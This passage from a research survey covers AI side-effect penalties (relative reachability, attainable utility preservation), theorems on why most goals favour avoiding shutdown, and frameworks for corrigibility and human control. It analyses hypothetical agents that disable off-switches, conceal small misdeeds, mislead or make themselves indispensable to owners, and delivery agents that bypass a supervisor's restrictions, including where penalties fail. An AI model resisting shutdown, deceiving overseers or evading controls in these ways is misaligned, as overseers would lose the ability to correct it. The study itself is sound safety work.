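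The extra reward also gives the agent a reason to prevent other people from closing options. Eating the sushi makes every future task that involves it impossible, so the agent takes it away from the person who wants to eat it. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that starts each future task from the baseline state. The real agent gets the reward for a task only when both agents have reached the goal. If they need n and n′ steps, the value of the task is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers, so the real agent gains nothing by being closer to the goal than the imaginary one.

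In a world without chance, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. The shortfall from the baseline is γⁿ′ − min(γⁿ, γⁿ′), which equals max(γⁿ′ − γⁿ, 0), the term that relative reachability averages. Krakovna and colleagues prove that an agent with no current task can do no better than follow the baseline in such a world, but they don't extend the proof to worlds with chance. Suppose a visitor walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the visitor alone in those cases and keep the vase safe in the rest. To do so, it would have to compare the results of its actions with what would have happened under the baseline given the same chance events, and it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

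The derivation partly justifies relative reachability. Expecting an unknown next task is a reason to keep states reachable, but not to leave the sushi alone. Krakovna and colleagues added the imaginary second agent because they wanted the agent to leave the sushi alone too.

Their experiments follow this division. The agent took the sushi in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. Both versions avoided side effects in a world with a vase, a world with a box and a small version of the puzzle game Sokoban. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start failed in the last two. On a slightly larger Sokoban puzzle, the exact method ran out of memory, but a neural network that estimated the values reduced side effects from 3 per episode to about 1.

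### Which variants of AUP work

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in small gridworlds, including Options, Damage, Interference and Offset, where the agent moves between squares and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. In Options, the shortest route to the goal permanently pushes a crate into a corner. In Damage, the shortest route crosses the path of a pacing person, who disappears if the agent bumps into them. The agent earns 1 for completing its task. The experimenters subtract 2 from its score if it causes the side effect, but the agent never observes this deduction.

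Each trial used 30 auxiliary goals, each made by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The other settings were λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996. The agents learned over 6,000 episodes, the first 4,000 with random moves. Model-free AUP relied only on Q-learning. The other AUP variants used the auxiliary values that model-free AUP had learned, but planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time to see which ones mattered.

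| Agent | Options | Damage | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP (stepwise baseline) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, penalizing losses only | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | pass |
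| No penalty | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The agent with no penalty fails Options and Damage because it goes straight to the goal. It passes Offset and Interference because it has no reason to put the vase back or touch the pallet. These two worlds therefore only test whether a penalty makes the agent behave worse.

Relative reachability fails Offset because Turner and colleagues gave it an inaction baseline. They expected it to pass with AUP's design choices, and Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments support this. With a stepwise baseline, relative reachability and AUP both did well in the sushi, vase and box worlds. The gridworlds therefore show that the baseline matters, but they give no evidence that random goals protect more than a list of states does. Counting only losses makes no difference in these four worlds, though it does in a fifth, Correction, which has an off-switch.

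In the abstract of the first version, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Turner and colleagues presented AUP as matching or outperforming relative reachability. Turner's dissertation reprints the paper under its published title, with the same formulas, settings, and results for the AUP variants, but leaves relative reachability out of the table.

How experimenters set the penalty's weight affects how much these results mean for practice. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight that scored best on a measure that included the side effects. Real designers couldn't do this, since they would need to know the side effects in advance. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues instead chose the largest weight that still let the agent do its job, which doesn't require knowing the side effects.

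### Why random goals can protect the true one

Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to protect the crate. In larger worlds, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used only one. This suggests that the ability to pursue one goal is related to the ability to pursue others, since otherwise designers would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate.

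A simple calculation suggests why a few random goals can be enough. Imagine a world with 20 states, where the agent could settle in any of them, and an action that puts 10 of them out of reach. Half the time, a random goal's best state is among those lost. The penalty is zero only if all five random goals have their best state among the remaining ten, which has a 1 in 32 chance. On average, the best reward still within reach falls from 20/21 to 10/11 per step. At γ = 0.996, a reward of 1 per step forever adds up to 250 after discounting, so the average loss is about 11 units per goal. If the true goal also depends on which states are reachable, the same action puts it at risk.

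How well random goals protect against damage depends on what share of states an action makes unreachable. If the action makes only 1 state in 100 unreachable, there is a 95% chance that five random goals all keep their best state, and the penalty is then zero. The lost state may be the only one people care about. Random goals therefore protect well against broad damage, such as a crate wedged in a corner, but poorly against narrow damage to something valuable.

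Both groups suggest ways to make the protection less arbitrary. Krakovna and colleagues would weight some states more than others, learning the weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues would first train an agent to handle vases, clean, and make widgets with the factory's equipment, then use those jobs as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious job. The agent would then lose reward for breaking vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, without anyone having to list these as side effects.

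The discount factor, γ, also matters. When γ is low, attainable utility depends mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even walking changes it and is penalized. When γ is very close to 1, the auxiliary values take longer to learn. In Options, γ = 0.996 worked best.

### Correcting the agent at step 10

Passing these gridworlds means avoiding side effects that the experimenters had chosen in advance. The delayed specification game suggests a more direct test: let the agent act, tell it a new goal, and measure how well it can do by that goal's standard. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli did this in Options and Damage, with the correction at step 10. An agent's score under a later goal R is

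R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γ⁹R(s₉) + γ¹⁰ × V∗(s₁₀)

The first ten terms are the reward the agent collects before the correction, measured by the later goal, and the last term is the best it can still do afterwards. The AUP agent had 20 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.01. Its settings are not comparable with those of the earlier tests, because the penalty was averaged over these goals without SCALE and the episode continued after the agent reached its goal.

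They compared it with an agent that had no penalty, on three kinds of later goal: 1,000 new random goals, the designers' true goal, and the exact negation of the true goal. The true goal gives a reward of 1 per step at the goal square and −2 per step if the side effect has happened. Neither agent knew any of these goals beforehand.

| AUP agent's lead over the plain agent | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
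| Random goals on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Average lead over the random goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median lead over the random goals | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Lead on the true goal | 472 | 495 |
| Lead on the negation of the true goal | −2 | −20 |

The total reward for a random goal cannot exceed 250, so AUP's average lead in Options is about 6% of the maximum. This lead is modest, but AUP was ahead on most of the goals, all of which were new to it. In Damage, AUP had no advantage on a typical random goal, although a few large leads raised its average lead slightly above zero.

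Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli don't know why the two worlds differ. It may be because the person in Damage keeps pacing, so the agent can't hold the world in any one state while the person is there. Removing the person would then help with many random goals. The AUP agent can still remove the person after the correction, so it would lose little by waiting, but it would gain only on the goals that need the person.

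The large leads on the true goal add little evidence. A permanent deduction of 2 per step adds up to about 500, so the leads mostly reflect that the plain agent caused the side effect and the AUP agent didn't, which the earlier tests had already shown. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli call the result unsurprising. The negation of the true goal is more informative because it rewards causing the side effect. The AUP agent does slightly worse here because it missed that reward before the correction, but it can still cause the side effect afterwards. It kept both options open, while the plain agent in Options could not get the crate out of the corner.

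They also trained an agent with the absolute values removed from the penalty, so that gains in attainable utility reduced its reward. Under the printed formula, losses would increase its reward, which should encourage it to push the crate into the corner. Yet they report that it followed the same policies as the AUP agent. Unless the printed formula has the wrong sign, something other than a penalty on lost options must have kept the crate out of the corner.

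### Does the theory justify the penalty?

Proposition 3.3 in the same paper writes the solution to the delayed specification game in a penalty-like form, with the odds of correction in place of λ. Designers who expect to correct the agent soon may therefore want a higher λ. But the proposition averages over the goals that might be the true one and subtracts gains from losses. AUP uses an arbitrary set of goals and penalizes gains as well as losses.

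The baseline also plays a different role in Proposition 3.3 than in AUP. In the proposition, it is a fixed amount at each step, so replacing it with the attainable utility of any other fixed policy, or leaving it out, wouldn't change the best policy. In AUP, the baseline changes with the agent's actions, and the absolute values make its level matter, as the vase and pallet examples show. We therefore can't use the game to decide which baseline is right.

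The two would even disagree in the sushi restaurant. With a prior spread evenly over single-state goals, the game's solution is close to the future-task reward without a baseline, and the agent that maximized that reward took the customer's sushi. AUP with a stepwise baseline leaves the sushi on the belt. Uncertainty about the goal can explain why an agent should keep its own options open, but with a prior like this one it gives the agent no reason to let other people close them. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli accept that choosing the baseline, and whether to penalize gains, is still "more of an art than a science".

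## Would such an AI let itself be switched off?

An AI that is switched off can't pursue any goal, so an AI that maximizes its options has a reason to stay on. The delayed specification game leaves this problem out, because the person in it can announce a goal but can't switch the AI off.

Suppose the owners of the wire robot have an off switch. The robot has a POWER of 1 while the wire is unbent and 0 once it is off for good. If there is a one in ten chance that the owners press the switch at the next step, the robot's expected POWER is 0.9, and it can raise this to 1 by cutting the cable to the switch. Turner and colleagues warned of this kind of obstruction in their paper on the game.

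### Why most goals favour staying on

Even an AI with no special concern for its options usually has a reason to avoid shutdown. In their work on optimal policies, Turner and colleagues proved this for most reward functions, in a precise sense of "most". They model shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. This state has its own reward, like any other, so they don't assume that being off is bad.

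Suppose a robot can end up permanently in the workshop, in the yard or switched off. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. The off state has the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the best policy keeps the robot on. Each state is best equally often, but staying on is best twice as often as switching off because it allows the robot to end up in either the workshop or the yard.

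The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If shutdown is strictly best under some reward function, exchanging the reward of the off state with that of the workshop makes the workshop at least as good as anything else and makes shutdown worse. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on. "Most" refers to all the ways of shuffling one reward function's numbers among the states. For any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour staying on as favour shutdown.

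The majority of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown grows with the number of alternatives. If an agent can settle in any of *n* states besides the off state, and no two rewards are equal, shutdown is best in only 1 out of *n* + 1 cases. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the proven bound for one small world from a half to three quarters. The paper adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death the best outcome for the player in Pac-Man.

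These results assume that the world has finitely many states, and that the agent knows which state it is in and follows an exactly optimal policy. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to γ = 1. For smaller γ, Turner and colleagues need the futures available after one action to contain a relabelled copy of the futures available after the other, a symmetry that they concede is hard to satisfy.

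The count also weights every shuffled reward function equally. Designers try to choose good goals, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that a particular AI will resist shutdown.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reaches a similar conclusion without counting goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, an AI that is switched off too early achieves less of it, so an AI that regards its goal as settled has some incentive to make shutdown less likely. Clark concedes that he has shown the direction of this incentive but not its size. He also quotes the sceptic Gallow, who argues that we shouldn't give better than even odds that an agent with randomly chosen desires will promote its own survival.

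Other critics question how much follows from such results. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks an agent's options, so the tendency to seek power doesn't help predict what the agent will do. It argues that the tendency should be more predictive where near-absolute power is available. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will gather resources at other agents' expense. If agents saw full disempowerment as necessary to prevent shutdown, this conjecture would support the claim that they would disempower humanity.

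These doubts, like the one that Thorstad raises about AIs with several goals, matter less for an AI that maximizes POWER, because its designers have supplied the incentive themselves by making it maximize the ability to pursue goals. An AI can also cause trouble without a takeover, as the wire robot would by cutting a single cable.

### Penalizing gains as well as losses

AUP was partly designed to remove this incentive. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues explain why it penalizes gains in what an agent can do, as well as losses. People must stay able to give the agent the correct goal, even though nobody minds if it gets better at pursuing that goal. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't apply to a robot that hides in the factory to avoid a shutdown it expects, because the robot can do more in hiding than it could if it were switched off.

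AUP compares each action with doing nothing. If the owners are about to switch the wire robot off, doing nothing leaves it with an attainable utility of 0 for both paperclips and staples. Disabling the switch raises each figure to 10, a total gain of 20. If the owners intend to leave the robot on, doing nothing leaves both figures at 10, and switching itself off lowers each to 0, a total loss of 20. AUP penalizes both changes.

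Usually the robot is unsure what its owners will do. The penalties then depend on the probability that it assigns to a shutdown:

| Chance of shutdown if the robot does nothing | PENALTY for disabling the switch | PENALTY for switching itself off |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 18 | 2 |
| 10% | 2 | 18 |
| 0% | 0 | 20 |

A low chance of shutdown reduces what the robot loses by disabling the switch, but it reduces what the robot gains in the same proportion, so it doesn't create a loophole by itself. For example, if the robot has a 10% chance of losing its day's work, disabling the switch saves it a tenth of that work on average.

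Turner worked through similar cases in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. In one, a person has to take out the off-switch before pressing it. The agent at first thinks this is unlikely and stays where it is. When it sees the person reach for the switch, it realizes that it will almost certainly be shut down. Disabling the switch would now bring a large penalty, because doing nothing would lead to shutdown, so the agent still doesn't move. In another case, the agent is certain it will be shut down and can reach its goal only by disabling the switch, but the penalty outweighs everything it could gain.

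The agent accepts shutdown in these cases because doing nothing never brings a penalty. It defers to whatever would have happened without it, and this benefits the owners because what would have happened includes their decision to press the off-switch. The theorem Turner uses for the off-switch also applies to anything else that could disable the agent. A robot under a toppling shelf would therefore have the same reason to stand still, although its owners would much prefer it to step aside.

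### The Correction gridworld

Turner and colleagues tested this in Correction, a small gridworld with a goal square and an off-switch. The agent disables the switch by touching it. If the agent hasn't done so within two steps, it shuts down. A yellow indicator appears one step before the shutdown and turns red when it happens.

The agent can't reach the goal in two steps, so it has to choose between completing its task and leaving the switch alone. Under the same scoring as the other gridworlds, an agent that disables the switch and reaches the goal scores −1, and one that lets itself be shut down scores 0, the best available result.

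| Agent | Switch | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AUP (stepwise baseline) | left alone | Staying on is a large gain compared with the shutdown that inaction brings |
| AUP, inaction baseline | left alone | As above |
| AUP, penalizing losses only | disabled | Staying on loses nothing |
| Relative reachability | disabled | Staying on loses nothing |
| Model-free AUP | disabled | It compares only one step of inaction |
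| AUP, starting-state baseline | disabled | The values of the starting state assume that the agent can still disable the switch |
| No penalty | disabled | It heads for the goal |

The two agents that count only losses passed Options and Damage, the worlds with a crate and a pacing person, but still avoided shutdown. An agent that avoids side effects therefore won't necessarily accept being switched off. These two weren't penalized for avoiding shutdown because an agent that does so keeps every option it had. Turner had predicted in 2018 that relative reachability would fail a test of this kind.

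Model-free AUP and the starting-state variant leave the switch alone only if the penalty weight λ is above 1. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because at that weight the agent also avoids finishing the task and so has no reason to disable the switch. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so finishing the task brings a penalty of λ and a net reward of 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

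Turner and colleagues conclude that AUP agents are significantly easier to correct. The Correction test supports this for one way of resisting, disabling a device. The shutdown arrives on a fixed schedule, and there is no person for the agent to mislead, persuade or avoid. Of the five demands that Soares and colleagues made of a corrigible agent, the test bears mainly on the one about preventing shutdown, and covers only the simplest way to violate that demand.

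### Why one step of inaction is not enough

Model-free AUP fails because the formula compares an action with doing nothing for only one step. The Q∗ of doing nothing is calculated as if the agent follows the best policy from the next step on. In Correction, the best policy for almost any auxiliary goal is to disable the switch at that next step.

Turner and colleagues show the effect with a single auxiliary goal that gives 1 per step while the agent is on and 0 while it is off. As in Correction, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. With γ = 0.996, an agent that disables the switch at step 1 and stays on forever collects

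1 + 0.996 + 0.996² + … = 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250

For doing nothing at step 1, they give

0.996/(1 − 0.996) = 249

The difference is 1, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. If the agent compared staying on with actually being off, the difference would be 250 - 0, so the penalty would be 250.

The figure of 249 seems slightly too low. Under the rules as stated, an agent that waits one step and then disables the switch is never off, so it also collects 250 and the penalty should be 0. With either figure, the one-step comparison misses almost all of the effect.

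Scaling doesn't make the penalty large enough to deter the agent from disabling the switch. SCALE is 249 here, so with λ = 0.67, a penalty of 1 reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 1/249, or less than 0.003, when the task is worth 1. The penalty of 250 would reduce it by about 0.67.

The agents that passed Correction avoid this by simulating inaction until step 9, the same remedy as for the vase dropped from a building. At the end of the simulation, the agent is still on if it has disabled the switch and off if it hasn't, so disabling it brings a large penalty. Turner and colleagues found that the length of the simulation didn't matter as long as it covered the relevant events.

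The result therefore depends on how well the agent's model predicts the shutdown. Outside a gridworld, the agent would have to predict when its owners will switch it off, and simulate far enough ahead to include that moment. If a shutdown is due at step 12 but the simulations end at step 9, the agent is still on in both simulated futures, so there is almost no penalty for disabling the switch at step 1. An agent that plans its work further ahead than it simulates inaction would therefore have a reason to disable the switch and could do so with almost no penalty.

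### When the penalty fails

Even with a perfect model, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that an agent leaves its off-switch alone if the scaled penalty for disabling it exceeds the extra utility it expects from staying on. Utilities in the post lie between 0 and 1, so a scaled penalty above 1 is enough for any goal.

Whether the penalty gets that high depends on a budget *N*, which also affects how much useful work the agent does. The post divides an action's impact by *N* times the impact of a mild reference action, such as making one paperclip. Suppose disabling the switch has 500 times the impact of making a paperclip. With *N* = 100, the scaled penalty is 5, and no goal can outweigh it. If the agent does too little useful work and the designers raise *N* to 1,000, the penalty falls to 0.5, and an agent that has more than 0.5 to gain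 will disable the switch. Turner proposes that designers start with a small budget and stop raising it as soon as the system is useful. But nothing guarantees that the system becomes useful before the budget is large enough for the agent to gain by disabling the switch.

A rough calculation for Correction supports the same conclusion. At λ = 0.67, the agent loses about 0.67 for disabling the switch and another 0.67 for reaching the goal, which earns a reward of 1. The total is about −0.34, so the agent prefers to shut down. If the reward were 2, the total would be about 0.66, and the agent would be expected to disable the switch.

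Soares and colleagues also wanted an agent to repair a broken switch or report the fault, but AUP gives it no reason to do either. Suppose the wire robot finds that its switch has failed, and that there is a 30% chance its owners would press a working one. If it does nothing, it stays on with an attainable utility of 20 across the two goals. If it repairs the switch, this falls to 14, so AUP penalizes the repair by 6. Telling the owners about the fault would bring much the same penalty.

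The stepwise baseline has a similar effect once the agent has disabled its off switch. Doing nothing then leaves the agent running, so it incurs no further penalty for staying on, but it would incur one for restoring the switch. Under the inaction baseline, staying on still differs from the shutdown that would have happened, so the penalty continues and the agent has some reason to restore the switch.

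An agent that avoids changing the chance of its own shutdown may also avoid informing people. Turner saw an advantage in penalizing such changes. If people promise to switch the agent off only when they see bad behaviour, any bad behaviour brings an extra penalty because it makes shutdown more likely. But by the same reasoning, he noted, the agent would do small bad things only if it was practically certain that nobody would find out. He listed concealment among the tactics that could defeat the penalty, and suggested also penalizing every action that doesn't advance the agent's task.

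In 2018, Turner argued that AUP neutralizes the drive for self-protection, at least where his theorem applies. He was more cautious in his 2022 dissertation, where he writes that he offers a way to reduce an agent's impact but no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

### Adding shutdown to the candidate goals

If an AI protects its ability to pursue every candidate goal, it seems natural to make "be switched off" one of them. People may well want the AI off, and an AI that made this impossible would then lose an option. For the wire robot, let being off at the end of the day be worth 10 under this new goal:

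| Situation | Paperclips | Staples | Being off |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, owners' switch works | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On, owners' switch disabled, robot can switch itself off | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On, nobody can switch the robot off | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The new goal stops the robot from destroying every means of shutting down. But as long as the robot can switch itself off, it keeps this option even if its owners have no working switch, so cutting their cable doesn't change any of the three figures.

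Giving the new goal more weight doesn't help much. Suppose that in the delayed specification game the robot receives 1 unit per step, γ is 0.9 and the owners announce their goal after one step. Let w be the probability that they want the robot off. If the robot stays on and waits, it receives 9 whatever they announce, because it can switch itself off if they want that. If it switches off now, it receives 10 if they want it off and nothing otherwise, which averages 10w. Switching off now is therefore better for the robot only if w is above 0.9.

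At w = 0.5, going off now is worth 5 and staying on is worth 9. The robot would therefore give up as much as 4 units to prevent a press that came before the announcement, assuming that it learns nothing from the press. At w = 0.95, going off is worth 9.5, so the robot switches itself off before anyone asks. Its incentive changes from preventing shutdown to causing it when w passes 0.9. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with neither incentive. A robot that maximizes expected reward treats shutdown like any other irreversible commitment, and the threshold here is the same as for bending the whole coil into paperclips.

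Adding shutdown to AUP's auxiliary set makes the penalty for disabling the switch smaller. When the owners are about to press the switch, the robot can attain the goal of being off whether or not it disables the switch, so this goal adds nothing to PENALTY. But the goal does increase SCALE, by which PENALTY is divided.

A trained agent might stay on even when shutdown is its only goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that confuses reward with value, so that it finds the steps towards a goal rewarding in themselves. If its goal is to shut down, each step towards shutdown gives it some reward, so it may do better by taking such steps indefinitely than by shutting down.

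Designers could instead make the goal depend on the people: the robot should be off if its owners press their switch. A cut cable would then count as a loss. Designers could also protect the switch with a separate term in the agent's utility. However, Clark warns that an AI can leave people's authority formally intact and still make sure they never use it. An AI can lower the chance of an override without harming anyone, for example by making itself indispensable. The wire robot could keep the switch working while making its owners depend on its deliveries every hour.

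Clark's argument is about an AI that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. The wire robot is unsure of its goal, but it also places no value on real correction under the R′ design, which maximizes a reward with a fixed chance of correction built in. AUP does better. If the AI's model predicts that the owners would otherwise press the switch, talking them out of it increases attainable utility, so AUP penalizes it as heavily as cutting the cable.

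## Whose options should be preserved, the AI's or the people's?

POWER, relative reachability and the AUP penalty all measure what the AI could do in a given situation. Whether a designer measures the AI's options or its owners' hardly matters while the AI follows their orders, because they can use its abilities, but it does matter once the AI stops following orders.

The wire robot that locks its goal panel keeps all its own options while its owners lose theirs, and AUP wouldn't penalize it for this. The robot can also give up its own options while preserving its owners'. Suppose the owners can bend wire by hand, though less efficiently. If the robot leaves the coil on their workbench and switches itself off, it can make nothing, but they can still turn the coil into 6 units of whichever product they want.

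Heitzig and Potham (*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, 2026) object that AUP and relative reachability measure lost options from the agent's perspective and leave out what people can do. Han and Boyle (*From Emergence to Reversibility*, 2026) likewise describe AUP as protecting a single agent's future options and propose protecting the supervisor's ability to intervene instead.

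### Non-obstruction

In 2020, Turner proposed a test of the people's options, which he called non-obstruction. Let P be a goal that people might have. V_P(on) is how well they would do by that goal, on average, if they pursued it with the AI running, and V_P(off) is how well they would do if they had left it off. The AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in the set

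The AI doesn't know which goal people have, so it can't choose a different policy for each possible goal. But people act differently depending on their goal, so the AI can serve many possible goals if it lets people's actions determine what happens.

With two goals, the test works like this for the wire robot:

| What the robot does | Owners' paperclips | Owners' staples | Non-obstructive? |
|---|---|---|---|
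| Stays off, so the owners work by hand | 6 | 6 | (comparison) |
| Makes paperclips whatever they ask for | 10 | 0 | no |
| Makes whichever product they ask for | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Stands idle | 6 | 6 | yes |
| Obeys, but bends half the coil into paperclips before they can reach the panel | 10 | 5 | no |
| Brings them a second coil, then ignores them | 12 | 12 | yes |

The last two rows show that non-obstruction differs from corrigibility. A robot can accept every correction and still obstruct its owners by working too fast for them, and one that accepts no correction can leave them better off under either goal. AUP would penalize the second robot for fetching the coil.

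Turner concluded that non-obstruction is what people really want from a corrigible AI. He still recommended building AIs that people can correct, because it is hard to know in advance that an uncorrectable AI won't obstruct any of a wide range of goals.

The test has some awkward results. Suppose the robot could teach its owners a better way to make staples by hand, raising the staple figure from 6 to 10, but the lessons would use a little wire and lower the paperclip figure to 5.9. Strict non-obstruction forbids the lessons, even if the owners don't yet know which product they need and would gladly accept the trade. In reply to an objection of this kind, Turner agreed to a small margin, such as requiring the AI to leave people at least 98% as well off for each goal. The lessons would then pass, since 98% of 6 is 5.88.

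Whether an AI obstructs people also depends on how competent they are. If the robot takes orders only through a forty-step code, it obstructs nobody who types perfectly, but real owners would make mistakes. Turner's definition therefore uses the plans people would really follow. Comparing the AI with leaving it off can also mislead, because almost any AI passes if a worse one would otherwise arrive and destroy everything. To avoid this, Turner compares the AI with what people could achieve by their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month or a year. He presents non-obstruction as a way to think about an AI's effects, and doesn't expect an AI to calculate it.

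### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, put non-obstruction and corrigibility into one mathematical model, in which events happen in this order:

1. The AI acts.
2. A person asks it to shut down, or doesn't.
3. The AI decides how to respond.
4. The AI and any helpers it has built either shut down or keep running.
5. The person receives some utility, where zero marks a neutral level.

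The model separates the AI's decision from the shutdown itself because an AI that has built a disobedient helper can't shut everything down, even if it tries. Carey and Everitt then define three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the person asks for shutdown, the AI and its helpers shut down. This must hold even where the AI expected no such request.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to do worse by letting the AI continue.
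- **Caution:** shutting the AI down would leave the person with an average utility of at least zero.

An AI is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. Vigilance describes the person, but an AI can undermine it by lying or withholding information. A person who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant, but better information lets them ask less often without missing a case where they should.

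Suppose the wire robot plans to reorganize its owners' workshop. The plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to them, and they will learn which before the robot starts. If they shut the robot down, they normally end up with 0.

| Robot | Good plan | Bad plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three conditions | 4 | 0, because they shut it down | 2 |
| Ignores the request | 4 | −6 | −1 |
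| Misleads them, so that they don't ask | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| Obeys and informs them, but has made shutdown cost them 8 | 4 | −6, which they prefer to −8 | −1 |

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable AI gives the person an average utility of at least zero. Wherever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and the AI obeys. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good. The person therefore does at least as well as if they always shut the AI down, and caution guarantees that always shutting it down gives an average utility of at least zero.

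The robot in the last row has made itself indispensable. It obeys, and its owners are vigilant, but they have no good moment to switch it off. It passes Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction because letting it run is worth −1 and shutting it down is worth −8. It would fail Turner's original comparison if it made itself indispensable after its owners switched it on. They would have had 0 without the robot, so switching it on left them worse off by 1. The results differ because Carey and Everitt compare continuing with a shutdown that comes after the AI has already acted.

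They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, as long as the goals under consideration don't make people less vigilant. This partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility may be the only way to be non-obstructive. If an AI sometimes disobeys or lets vigilance lapse, this would leave people much worse off under some goal they might have had.

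An AI could instead work out when it should shut down, which would spare people from watching it constantly. Carey and Everitt show that this doesn't leave people in control. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it knows the user's real wishes so well that it still shuts down whenever it should. This good behaviour depends on the goal the user happens to have. If the user came to care only about the chatbot obeying, it would give them a utility of −1, whereas shutting it down would give 0.

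Even a shutdown instructable AI may manipulate people if it does enough good to compensate. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A more basic problem is that vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility, and designers who could write that utility down would have much less need to correct the AI.

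Carey and Everitt suggest that AUP and the future-task reward could help with caution, since both favour small or reversible effects without requiring anyone to know the person's utility. A robot that leaves its wire unbent also leaves its owners something to work with after they switch it off. But preserving the robot's options doesn't always preserve its owners' options. The robot doesn't need its owners' pliers, so throwing them away wouldn't change its own attainable utility. The owners could then make nothing by hand, so if they switched the robot off, they couldn't make even the things they used to make without it.

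### Restrictions that stop working

People can also lose control of a group of AI agents even when no agent disobeys. Han and Boyle describe a delivery system in which planners issue routes, checkers verify them and dispatchers send out the vehicles. The supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. Over time, the checkers learn to store verified routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. Deliveries speed up, and every agent stays within its permissions. But when the supervisor next withholds routes into a region, a checker passes a stored route to a dispatcher through a repaired link, and vehicles keep entering the region.

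The agents have gained options, and the supervisor has lost one, although no one removed it. Han and Boyle propose that at every stage of the system's growth, the supervisor must have at least one intervention that keeps the worst-case probability of the forbidden effect below a set limit while keeping useful service above a set minimum. Switching everything off always keeps the probability below the limit, but it doesn't meet the requirement because it also stops the useful service.

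In the delivery system, the supervisor could add a gate that releases a vehicle only with a current authorization for its region, and test the gate before the agents learn to do without fresh routes. Han and Boyle acknowledge that the hard part is knowing in advance that a restriction is about to fail. Even if the gate works, the supervisor may have no proof that it does, for example if the records leave out a dispatcher that could bypass it. Their paper is a research agenda without experiments, so it doesn't show how often restrictions fail in this way.

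### Treating every goal as a step towards others

In January 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell suggested that an AI could learn to respect other people's options from the way it handles its own subgoals. Someone who cares only about baking a cake doesn't mind if the oven melts afterwards, but when they go out to buy cocoa for the cake, they still need the oven intact. An instrumental goal, meaning a step towards another goal, comes with unstated limits on what a person may ruin in reaching it.

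A cook in a restaurant has two more limits. They don't know what later customers will order, so they avoid wasting ingredients that any dish might need. They also share the kitchen, so they put the eggs back where the other cooks will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money help with nearly every task, so a cook who cares about the restaurant leaves them free for the others, even if taking them all might help with one cake.

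Wentworth and Lorell propose building an AI that treats even its highest goals in this way, with no final goal above them. It would avoid interfering with subgoals that are useful for many ends, act predictably and make its plans easy to check. If most people's goals depend on the same few subgoals, protecting those subgoals would protect most people. The wire robot would leave some wire unbent, keep the workbench clear and label the drawer where it put the pliers.

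The proposal has no formal definition or experimental test. It also relies on goals overlapping, as AUP does when it uses random auxiliary goals. The cooks in the restaurant hold back because they share a final goal, and Wentworth and Lorell admit that a cook devoted to the restaurant may not care about a taxi driver in another city. Their AI would have no such goal to help it decide whose subgoals count when two people need the same wire. A cook who goes home in the middle of service makes everyone else's work harder, so an AI that reasons like a good cook could refuse to shut down unless it counts people's ability to shut it down among the subgoals it protects.

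One critic of the proposal argued that constraints tend to be either crippling or easy to get around. Every paperclip uses wire that somebody might want for staples, so a robot that strictly avoided making any other task harder would never start work. If designers loosen the constraint enough to permit ordinary work, a capable AI may find harmful actions that the looser constraint also permits. An AI that answers to a particular person can stop and ask when an action looks less reversible than usual, but the proposed AI doesn't necessarily have anyone to ask. The critic still thought the idea might be useful for finding rules of thumb for corrigible behaviour, or examples for training it.

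### Making people's power the AI's objective

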